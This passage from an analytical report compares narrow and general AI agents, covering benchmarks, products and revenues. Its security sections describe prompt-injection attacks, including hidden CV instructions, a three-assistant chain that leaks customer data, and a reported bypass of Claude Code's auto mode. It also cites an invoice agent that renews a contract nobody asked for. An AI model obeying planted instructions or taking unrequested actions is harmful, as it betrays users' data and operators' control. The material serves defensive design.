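2. For each CV, the software starts a separate copy of the model that has no tools and reads only that CV.
3. Each copy fills in a fixed form with, for instance, a number of years and a yes or no for the degree. The software rejects any other output.
4. Ordinary code ranks the 200 forms and returns the top five.

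The hidden line now reaches only the copy that reads that applicant's CV. It might make that copy report 30 years of experience instead of three, but the applicant could have done the same by lying in the visible text. It can't affect the other 199 forms, because nothing that has read it helps to fill them in.

The employer gives up some flexibility in return. If a model then reads the top five CVs to explain why they are good, instructions hidden in a CV can influence the explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the main model write a template with blanks and having separate copies of the model fill them in from each CV, but a dishonest CV can still produce a false entry.

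The cost of security varies widely among their other examples:

| Agent | Restriction | What users lose | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Carries out only requests that resemble those on an approved list | Help with requests the developers did not expect | Trigger a request on the list |
| Email and calendar assistant | Fixes its sequence of actions before reading any messages | Little, for most requests | Change the recipient or text of an email |
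| Medication-leaflet chatbot | Displays only passages from the leaflet | Answers that respond flexibly to the question | Make it leave out a relevant warning |
| Programming agent | Sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions | Explanations and examples | Very little, if the format is strict enough |

The programming agent serves one profession but loses a lot, because programmers constantly use code and documentation written by strangers. So the variety of an agent's inputs and actions seems to matter more than whether its maker sells it to one profession.

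These patterns work best when the designer knows in advance what form the answer will take. No designer could specify that for "sort out my inbox", but a general agent can still restrict its own actions for each request. If it is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it can commit, before opening the calendar, to only reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry then can't add another action or change the address, though it could alter the text of the email. This approach fails when the next step depends on what the last one found, as it usually does in debugging.

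Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt that general agents need such strict limits. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with browser-control tools against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic reviewer, was 5.83%.

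These rates are very low for Claude, but they don't rule out a successful attack. The attacks targeted an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not cover an attacker who has studied the current system. An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.09% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode by a different method, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended programming agents in an isolated environment with limited network access.

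### Why breadth and length make testing harder

A narrow job gives testers a standard for what the agent should do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent might try to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier may be on the approved list and the price within the spending limit, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. A tester can mark the renewal as an error because the job was to process invoices. If the instruction had been to "keep the office running", it would be much less clear whether the agent had done anything wrong.

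Broader agents also have more combinations of tools to test, and two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. OpenAI gives the example of access to sensitive data combined with a way to send messages, and recommends testing capabilities both alone and in combination. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 tools form 10 pairs and 50 tools form 1,225. At ten minutes per pair, testing would take less than two hours for 5 tools and more than 200 hours for 50.

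Checking tools in pairs may not be enough, since the three abilities Willison describes can come from three different tools. Five tools form 10 groups of three, and 50 tools form 19,600. Updates add to the work. OpenAI warns that a connection that can only read data now may later gain the ability to change it, and someone would then have to recheck that tool with the other 49.

But a single rule can cover many combinations of tools. Suppose that, of the 50 tools, 20 read private data, 15 bring in untrusted content, 10 send information out and 5 do none of these. There are 3,000 ways to pick one tool from each of the first three groups. Requiring approval before any of the 10 sending tools can run covers all 3,000, provided the approval works and the tools are in the right groups. Breadth makes exhaustive testing impractical, which is a reason to rely more on permissions.

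Long tasks create a different problem because each step is another chance for error. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 10 steps 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks from the outset and gets every step of them wrong, but makes no mistakes in the rest. It still succeeds at 99% of steps, yet it completes 99% of its tasks however long they are. A reviewer can catch most errors that come from early misunderstandings by checking the plan, but has to check throughout if errors occur at random.

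Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If the agent in the independent case repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly would rise from 37% to about 61%. If instead a check after every ten steps caught any error, and the agent could then repeat those ten steps once, its chance would be about 91%.

This calculation supports Drexler's preference for bounded tasks, but not necessarily narrow products, because a general agent can also work in short, checked stages. The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent can rewrite a paragraph but can't take back an email to a customer, so the check has to come before any step that is hard to reverse. The number of steps a system takes in a row depends mainly on its autonomy. A narrow invoice agent running unattended may take hundreds, while a general chatbot may take two before it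 waits for its user.

### When there are many narrow assistants

A company that chooses narrow assistants may need a lot of them. Suppose it replaces one agent that has 50 tools with ten assistants that have five each. Each assistant has 10 pairs of tools, so there are 100 pairs to test instead of 1,225. But the company now has ten products to supervise, perhaps from ten suppliers. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of every agent that records who is responsible for it, what it is for, which systems and data it can reach, and what it can do. Someone has to keep all ten entries up to date, and to notice when an action that looks normal in one assistant's log is suspicious given what is in another's. A small company might do this badly even if it could supervise one general agent well.

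If the ten assistants share a model, they also share its weaknesses, which makes them poor checks on each other. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of a worker's errors. Together they will miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they always miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Drexler describes diversity as essential to independent checks, but using several models costs more and gives the company more systems to understand. With a shared model, every assistant also benefits when the developer fixes a fault.

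Connecting the assistants causes the most serious difficulty. The company avoided testing 1,125 pairs of tools only because the tools in each pair belonged to different assistants. If the assistants can exchange messages freely, one tool's output can again affect how any other tool is used.

Suppose one assistant summarises emails from customers, a second looks up customer records, and a third sends replies. The email assistant handles untrusted content but has no private data, the records assistant has private data but no outside contact, and the reply assistant can send messages but has no direct access to untrusted content or private data. Each satisfies Meta's rule on its own. An attacker emails the company a hidden instruction, which the email assistant copies into its summary. The records assistant follows the instruction and retrieves another customer's details, which the reply assistant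 then sends to the attacker. Together, the three have everything the attack requires, although each may have passed its own tests. A cheat or shortcut that one agent uses could also spread to the others through the same connections.

Drexler acknowledges that some arrangements of safe components could produce unexpected and harmful behaviour, and that avoiding agent-like behaviour among interacting services needs further study. He still thinks the problem is easier than controlling one self-modifying agent, because developers can see the components and change how they fit together. His argument is plausible when one team designs the whole system, but less so when a company connects products from ten suppliers, none of which has tested the combined system.

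One remedy, based on the map-reduce pattern, is to let the email assistant pass on only a customer number and one of five categories of complaint, which leaves an attacker nowhere to put an instruction. The records assistant should also accept only the number of the customer who wrote in, which ordinary software can check against the sender's address. The company would then have to apply Meta's rule to the three assistants as a group, and test them again whenever it added a fourth. It would also lose some of the flexibility it wanted from connecting them, since a customer's unusual problem might fit none of the five categories.

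## Controlled comparisons of general and specialised systems

People who argue for narrow assistants often assume that these systems do their job better than a general agent would. Even a small advantage matters where errors have serious consequences. Researchers can test the assumption by giving both kinds of system the same tasks and scoring the results. Most of these tests compare written answers, so they provide little evidence about agents that send emails or make payments unattended. Their results also go out of date quickly.

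### Two medical studies with opposite results

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' questions using medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate sells a rival tool called Expert AI. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports on a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone that compared both tools with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

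The NYU researchers began with 500 questions from two public benchmarks, HealthBench and MedQA, and had three AI models grade the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models could have trained on the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system wrote it. The general models outperformed the clinical tools on both benchmarks and on the physicians' questions.

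OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It complained about the contaminated benchmarks and alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced, and had no rigorous standard for a correct answer.

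The contamination complaint is a weak objection to the 100 real queries, which two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered the most compelling part of the study. UpToDate's complaint is stronger, because the researchers published their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Ghassemi also thinks this kind of rating favours general models because they write more fluently.

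*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. (Jean Feng, the lead author, is not the Feng who proposed the five autonomy levels.) The researchers took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, lightly reworded them, and put them to OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The general models could search the web. A group of 149 practising physicians then made 1,156 comparisons. In each, a physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and chose the better one, or called them equal, on each of five dimensions.

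The main measure was the win difference, which is a system's wins minus its losses, divided by its total comparisons. In comparisons of OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, a win difference of about 30 points. Against all three rivals combined, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +24.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 30.8. Claude scored −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

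These figures don't mean that OpenEvidence was right 25% more often. The physicians judged which answer seemed more accurate, usually in about two minutes, and had no answer key. Feng and colleagues also recalculated the result in several ways:

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, without citations | +24.7 |
| Physicians also saw citations | +35.7 |
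| Only "much better" counted as a win | +9.6 |
| OpenEvidence gave the longer answer | +35.9 |
| OpenEvidence gave the shorter answer | +17.2 |
| Physicians with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 |
| Physicians without an account | +22.6 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 |

OpenEvidence leads in every row, but much of its lead comes from mild preferences. Answer length also matters, since GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and its win difference was close to zero when its answer was longer.

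OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng carried out a pre-specified analysis without knowing which system was which. These safeguards reduce the risk of bias in the analysis but can't correct an unrepresentative sample. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. The result among physicians without an account is reassuring, though they too had chosen to answer a survey from OpenEvidence.

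### Why the medical results could differ

Each study drew its real questions from a product of the type that performed better in that study. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU queries came from an organisation's version of ChatGPT. Physicians may take different problems to general and specialised products. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Feng and colleagues left out follow-up questions and requests to translate, summarise or write documents. Both studies' findings could therefore be correct for the questions they used.

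The source of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because both teams also used HealthBench questions. On those, the general models did better in the NYU study, while the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence. Any training on HealthBench answers should have helped the general models in both studies.

Differences between the graders may explain more. Feng and colleagues used 149 physicians from 36 states and matched them to questions by specialty. They describe the NYU panel as 12 physicians from one institution, with no known matching. A specialist may notice an outdated treatment that another doctor would miss. But even matched specialists often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and was only 0.09 for verifiability. With so much disagreement,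 a panel of 12 could easily reach a different result from a panel of 149.

AI graders are a further problem. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three models' combined ranking barely correlated with the physicians'. This weakens the benchmark half of the NYU study. However, the AI graders generally ranked OpenEvidence best, as the physicians did, so replacing physicians with AI would not by itself reverse the result.

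The studies also scored answers differently. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU physicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale. Two good answers might both get full marks on such a scale, though a physician comparing them side by side might prefer one. The NYU criteria included clarity, which suits a fluent general model, while Feng and colleagues' included source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built around medical references.

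Newer general models can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and did better than OpenEvidence in only one. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests, but it has no public version numbers. The best way to separate these explanations is to give both sets of questions to both groups of physicians and score the answers using both studies' methods. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers could do half of this now. This still wouldn't show whether either kind of system improves patients' health, which neither study measured.

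### Specialised models and specialised products

A specialised model is one trained further on material from one field. A specialised product may use such a model or, like Harvey, run on general models. Tests of specialised models therefore aren't enough to decide which product a doctor or lawyer should buy.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities where verified physicians had given advice. GPT-4.1 marked the models' answers against criteria based on that advice. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%.

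Yan and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform medical ones, but in their results the medical model Baichuan M3 beat two general models, Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). The models also differed greatly in size, which Yan and colleagues think explains much of the gap. Isolating the effect of medical training would have required comparing the same model before and after that training. GPT-4.1 may also have scored other OpenAI models too generously, although its scores correlated moderately (0.54) with physicians' scores in a check on 50 cases.

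The models took the main test without looking anything up, but a medical product would normally give its model access to references. In a separate test on cases from January 2026, access to medical sources raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small general model, from 8.7% to 15.5%, but raised GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Search can help a weak model substantially but may not make it competitive with a strong one. It also does little to correct the most common fault Yan and colleagues found in the leading models' worst answers, which was failing to apply sound medical knowledge to the particular patient.

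GPT-5.2's lead over the medical models is therefore compatible with OpenEvidence's lead over GPT-5.5. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation for its users. They gave the general models little instruction beyond each question, and acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the answers. Their study compares products roughly as a doctor would find them, and does not show how well a general model would do inside a scaffold designed for medicine.

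Specialised training may still be worthwhile in some fields. In July 2026, Thomson Reuters announced its own model, Thomson. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reports that Thomson performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 across legal and general benchmarks. Hron and Schwarz both work for Thomson Reuters, and the results are the company's own. In October 2026, general models held the top three places on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, with less than 0.3 percentage points separating them, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

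### Tests of legal research tools

In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions about US law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), a general chatbot (ChatGPT), and lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

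Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports that the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The legal tools scored 6 points higher on authoritativeness (citing relevant and valid sources). This criterion made up 40% of the overall score, so the lead was worth 2.4 points overall. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The difference in sources matters for oversight because a lawyer who receives a correct answer with poor citations still has to find the authorities before relying on it. Two equally accurate systems can therefore need different amounts of checking, though Vals AI didn't measure how long checking took. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or statute, its answer disclosed this and relied on its training instead, which sometimes earned partial marks.

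Legal tools often search only their own databases to make citations more reliable, but ChatGPT had better sources on questions that required the latest information because it searched the open web. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents. Technical faults stopped Counsel Stack and Midpage from answering seven questions between them.

Invented citations are the best-known danger in legal AI. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports more than 400 court cases worldwide involving citations or statutes fabricated by AI. Most involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. The count doesn't show which type of tool makes more errors per question, because far more people may be using the chatbots.

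The largest legal research companies are missing from the Vals AI results, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published. Vals AI's terms allowed this. A company with a bad score has more reason to withdraw, so the published results may overstate how well specialised tools perform. But the missing companies have large legal databases and might have done better on sources.

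The format may also have put the legal tools at a disadvantage. Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt and didn't use the tools' built-in workflows. Every participant struggled with the one question that asked for the law in all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT gave a correct answer but cited few authorities. Westlaw and LexisNexis now sell tools designed for 50-state surveys, and Vals AI expects a workflow built for them to do much better.

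A newer and stricter test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), also from Vals AI, gives AI agents case-law search, web search and document retrieval. According to *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on the Thomson Reuters model, lawyers wrote about nine requirements per question on average, and an answer gets credit under the main measure only if it meets all of them. The measure is this strict because a partly correct legal answer can look sound while leaving out something critical. If an agent met each of nine requirements 95% of the time, independently, it would pass only 63% of questions. The score is a better guide to how often a supervisor will need to correct an answer, but the test doesn't compare the products that lawyers can buy, because the agents all work with a common set of tools.

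An anonymous forum post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, hints at a less favourable result for specialised products. It relays scores from a Singapore legal benchmark of 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for the legal tool Lucio and 7.8% for Harvey. The post doesn't explain how the questions were chosen or the answers scored, so these figures are a reason to examine the benchmark but little more.

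### The same model with few tools or many

Comparisons between products can't isolate the effect of generality, because the products also differ in their models, data and instructions. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with different sets of tools. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, contains 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Ten models attempted the tasks with only the tools for that kind of task, and also with the tools for every kind, when they had to work out which ones they needed.

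Most models did substantially worse with all the tools, typically losing 10% to 30% of their original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 61% on the reasoning benchmark, falling from 61.3 to 24.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust, losing 7% on average. Nearly all of its loss came from one tool-use benchmark, where it fell from 96.1 to 72.9.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models did better on search tasks when they had extra tools, because they found uses for tools meant for something else. In one example, an agent with only web search needed six rounds of queries to find an AI model and learned little about it. An agent with every tool retrieved the full record by searching a catalogue of models directly, using a tool that a designer might have removed as irrelevant.

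Li and colleagues also tested whether giving the general agents more time or more attempts improved their results. More time helped at first, but accuracy then levelled off or fell. With several attempts, the agents produced more correct answers but often failed to recognise which attempt was correct. An owner therefore couldn't count on recovering the lost performance by paying for more computing power.

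This is good evidence that a larger action space can itself make an agent less reliable. It doesn't show that a company needs a separate narrow product, because a general agent's scaffold could hide most of its tools until a task required them. The models date from 2025, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others suggests that the loss of reliability depends heavily on the model.

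### Scaffolds built for one kind of task

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) provides newer evidence from tests run in September and October 2026. It compares a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Both were based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs. The table shows the better of Rodionov's two general agents.

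| Model and reasoning effort | General agent's score (%) | Specialised agent's score (%) | Gap (points) | Specialised agent's cost relative to the general agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 35 | 53 | 18 | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52 | 71 | 19 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77 | 92 | 15 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 91 | 98 | 7 | 1.5 times |

The gap narrowed to about 7 points with the strongest model, partly because both agents were approaching a perfect score. But specialisation removed a larger share of the remaining shortfall, about three-quarters with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort compared with about a quarter with GPT-5.5 at high effort. Whether the last few points should matter to a buyer depends on how serious a failure would be.

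The specialised agent had no extra rules or solutions. Its scaffold sorted its observations by level and attempt, and required it to keep a written account of how the game worked. The general agent could have done both, but had to think of doing so itself. Rodionov also tested using a simple script to decide when to reset the game after a loss, a step already explained in the agent's instructions. On its own, this change closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the two agents.

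With the newer GPT-5.6-sol, the general agent scored 77%, compared with 71% for the specialised agent using GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, and cost about a quarter as much. This fits the argument in *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* that new general models soon overtake older specialised systems. But when the specialised agent also used GPT-5.6-sol, it regained the lead, by 15 points. A specialist that can change models, as Harvey can, may therefore keep an advantage that one tied to an old model would lose.

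Some improvements also carry over between tasks. Rodionov instructed the general agent to stop and report when it was unsure, and a script then told it to continue. He developed this instruction on the puzzles, but it also raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a separate set of mazes. It made little consistent difference on practical command-line tasks.

Puzzles with clear scores differ greatly from tasks like handling billing complaints or legal research. The specialised agent also used more computation in every comparison. Some of its lead may therefore come from the extra computation rather than a better procedure, and Rodionov's experiments don't separate the two effects.

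### An auction between specialists and a generalist

In the experiments above, researchers decided which agent did each task. Qi and colleagues instead built a small economy that assigned tasks by auction. On questions about company finances, a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. A population of agents with one tool each averaged 52.5% after training, or 48% when the researchers removed the auction. So dividing the work seems to have helped a little, and the auction added more.

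The generalist added to this population had all four tools. Its copies multiplied around the 11th and 12th training tasks, but their number soon fell back to one. The numbers of specialists in company filings and in web search kept growing, to roughly five to eight agents each.

This is weak evidence about real markets, partly because the auction leaves out most of the reasons people might prefer a general product. It has no customers who want a single subscription, dislike explaining the same thing to several assistants, or already trust a particular company. Agents also can't change their bids after entering, whereas a struggling company can cut its prices. Creating a new specialist takes only a new set of instructions, while a real company may have to pay for data, sales staff and connections to its customers' software.

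Quality is also unusually easy to recognise in the simulation, because the benchmark rewards correct work straight away and bad agents quickly lose money. A company that buys a financial research tool may not discover an error for months, and in the meantime it might keep paying for whichever product looks more convincing. The generalist was also limited to improving by changing its instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to use all four tools well.

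Even if the result also held for real agents, it would not necessarily favour narrow products, because a company could sell the whole population as a single general agent.

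## What revenues, launches and access disputes show

Company accounts, product launches and share prices reflect some choices by real customers, whom Qi and colleagues' auction did not include. But most of the figures come from companies or investors that benefit when a product looks successful, and the same payment can count as revenue for both a general and a narrow product.

Suppose a law firm pays Harvey $100, and Harvey spends $30 on access to Anthropic's model. Harvey reports $100 of revenue from a narrow assistant, and Anthropic reports $30 from a model it also uses in general agents such as Cowork. If Anthropic's revenue later doubles, Cowork may be winning customers from Harvey, or Harvey may be growing and buying more access to the model.

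Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that first-half revenue was about 13.5 times what it was a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These totals combine sales of finished products such as Cowork with sales of model access, which companies such as Harvey buy for their own products.

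### Coding tools that became general agents

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. It plans, writes, tests and debugs software, and NASA engineers used it to write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A programming agent already has to read files and run commands, and the short programs it writes can also sort invoices or analyse sales, so turning it into a general agent takes less new technology than the change of market suggests.

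In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, which does office work in a similar way but hides the code from the user. Anthropic told investors that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after launch. The comparison favors Cowork because Anthropic had many more customers in early 2026 than a year earlier. In September 2026 the company began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product, so that users can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. Sacra, which sells research on private companies, reports that Pro and Max subscribers got the merged product first and can schedule recurring work with it.

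OpenAI's Codex has also moved beyond programming. Rodionov used it as the basis for puzzle-playing agents, and OpenAI uses it to review customer-service conversations and suggest improvements. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a separate general agent for office work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026), ChatGPT Work can create documents using data from applications such as Excel, and OpenAI says it can handle tasks that take several hours.

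Coding agents quickly became a large business. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the February figure implies about $208 million a month. Anthropic's first-half total and its growth in the third quarter imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion for the first quarter. At the February rate, Claude Code would have earned about $625 million of that, or 13%. Its share was probably higher because sales were still growing, but much of Anthropic's revenue must have come from other products and from selling access to its models.

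InterCapital also cites "independent enterprise survey data" that gives Claude 42% to 54% of business coding work and OpenAI about 21%. The same percentages appear in surveys that Menlo Ventures published in 2025. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so the figures are less independent than InterCapital suggests.

Rijo reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude's business plan for work other than coding, even though 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. If programmers account for most of the spending on Claude, a general product, its revenue is better evidence of demand for coding agents than of demand for general agents.

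Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, kept growing while Anthropic's Claude Code grew too. Its independent developer, Anysphere, bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding products. In November 2025, Anysphere announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion.

Cursor began as a customer of the model makers but later trained coding models of its own. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights. The following month SpaceX, which had merged with the model developer xAI, announced that it had secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor's sales show strong demand for a specialised coding product. Its own models and the SpaceX agreement are evidence that vertical integration is attractive even to a specialist with fast-growing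 revenue.

### Legal assistants and the model makers' plugins

Anthropic entered the legal market by adapting a general product, Cowork. At the end of January 2026, it released a set of free Cowork plugins, which are packages of instructions and connections for particular kinds of work. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) mentions plugins for legal work and marketing. The legal plugin helps with contract review and compliance. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost about 16% of its market value in one day in early February.

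The plugin did not include Westlaw's case law or its editors' notes, so it was a more direct threat to tools that review a firm's own contracts than to legal research databases. Investors sold the shares before anyone could know how many law firms would switch. Thomson Reuters has since built the Thomson model, described in the previous section, and can combine it with its own databases.

Harvey continued to grow after Anthropic's launch. It had reported about $190 million in annual recurring revenue at the start of 2026, and in March investors valued it at $11 billion. Its rival Legora raised money at a $5.55 billion valuation the same month. The investors who set these valuations own shares in the companies. OpenAI also has some reason to want Harvey to succeed, because it supplies Harvey with models and its start-up fund, an early backer, holds a stake.

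Harvey's valuation was about 58 times its revenue, so investors were mostly paying for future growth. They might have expected lawyers to keep buying a separate product for decades, or a model maker to buy Harvey for its customers and staff and then add its features to a general agent. Investors would profit either way, so the price doesn't show which outcome they expected.

Renewals would be better evidence than revenue, which responds more slowly because a firm that has decided to leave may keep paying until its contract ends. Harvey now offers Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the model that also runs Cowork, so a law firm can compare the two products without much difference in the underlying model. If firms that have tried Cowork with the legal plugin still renew Harvey at the same price, they must value its scaffold, sources or support.

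### OpenAI Presence and the 75% claim

Presence, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is the clearest case of a maker of general models selling narrow agents. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a product for building agents that answer customers by voice or chat, make sales calls or handle employees' requests. Each deployment starts with one job, such as resolving billing issues or supporting insurance claims, and the agent gets only the information and system access that job requires.

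To handle a billing complaint, the agent works out what the customer wants, verifies their identity, looks up the account and applies the company's policy. It can then take an action the company has approved in advance. The company also decides when the agent needs permission and when a person should take over. Before launch, its staff can test the agent on common requests, unusual cases and high-risk scenarios. After launch, Codex examines the conversations that went wrong and proposes changes, which staff can test against the current version before approving them.

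A business that bought Presence for billing, insurance claims and IT requests would have three narrow agents from one supplier. The agents could share policies and tests but have different permissions. So the market could concentrate in a few companies while the number of narrow products keeps growing. Testers would still know what each agent should do, which is the main benefit of a narrow job for oversight. But the business would depend more on OpenAI, which supplies the model, the agent, the tests and the tool that suggests improvements. If OpenAI's model fails to detect an error, the agent, the tests and the tool could all miss it, unless the business checks the results in another way.

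OpenAI's main evidence that Presence works comes from its own English-language phone line, where the company says the agent resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help. SiliconANGLE describes the same figure as the share of OpenAI's support requests that the platform "processes", which could include requests it doesn't resolve. If an agent processed 750 of 1,000 requests and resolved 80% of those, it would have resolved 600, or 60% of the total.

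OpenAI's wording is the more specific of the two, but it does not define "resolved". A call can end without an employee's help even though the problem remains, because the caller hung up in frustration or received a wrong answer and discovered it a week later. A useful resolution rate would count how many callers contacted the company again about the same problem and include a check of a random sample of calls marked as resolved.

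Even if OpenAI's 75% were reliable, it would be hard to compare with Fin's average of 76%. OpenAI's figure covers one company's callers, many of whom presumably have questions about accounts and subscriptions, while Fin's covers many businesses with different products and policies. A bank's fraud line might have a much lower rate than a shop's delivery line using the same agent. To find out which product was better, a business would have to split its own requests between them at random and define success the same way for both.

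OpenAI also reports that the improvement process reduced transfers to employees by 15 percentage points in ten days. If that brought the transfer rate to its current 25%, it was 40% before. Transfers may have fallen because the agent got better at solving problems or because it became less likely to hand over calls it can't resolve. To tell which, a supervisor has to review some of the calls that no employee took. Because the agent can change this quickly, a test from two weeks ago may no longer reflect how it answers.

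The launch revealed more about OpenAI's strategy than about customer demand. OpenAI named three large companies as building on Presence. The bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support for everyday banking, IAG was "exploring" support during events such as severe weather, and SoftBank was testing Japanese conversations. OpenAI offered the product only to selected large businesses, with its own engineers or approved consultants leading each installation. This work is expensive and resembles what specialist vendors already do. Even with a general model, each customer's systems evidently still had to be connected and its policies written down.

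### Frontier and the companies that own the records

OpenAI took a broader approach with Frontier, a platform it launched in February 2026 for building and managing many agents across a company's existing software. Goldman names Intuit, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among its first customers. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that at her previous company she had assessed hundreds of software vendors and spent months connecting the tools she chose. Each tool did one job and could not exchange information with the others. She wanted a single platform where people and agents could use the same data under similar access controls.

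Salesforce and Microsoft are making a different bet. They expect customers to prefer agents inside the software that already holds their records.

| Product | What the customer gets | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Presence | An agent for one customer-service, sales or internal job | Tests, permissions and installation in one package |
| OpenAI Frontier | A platform for many agents that work across different software | One place to manage agents and their access |
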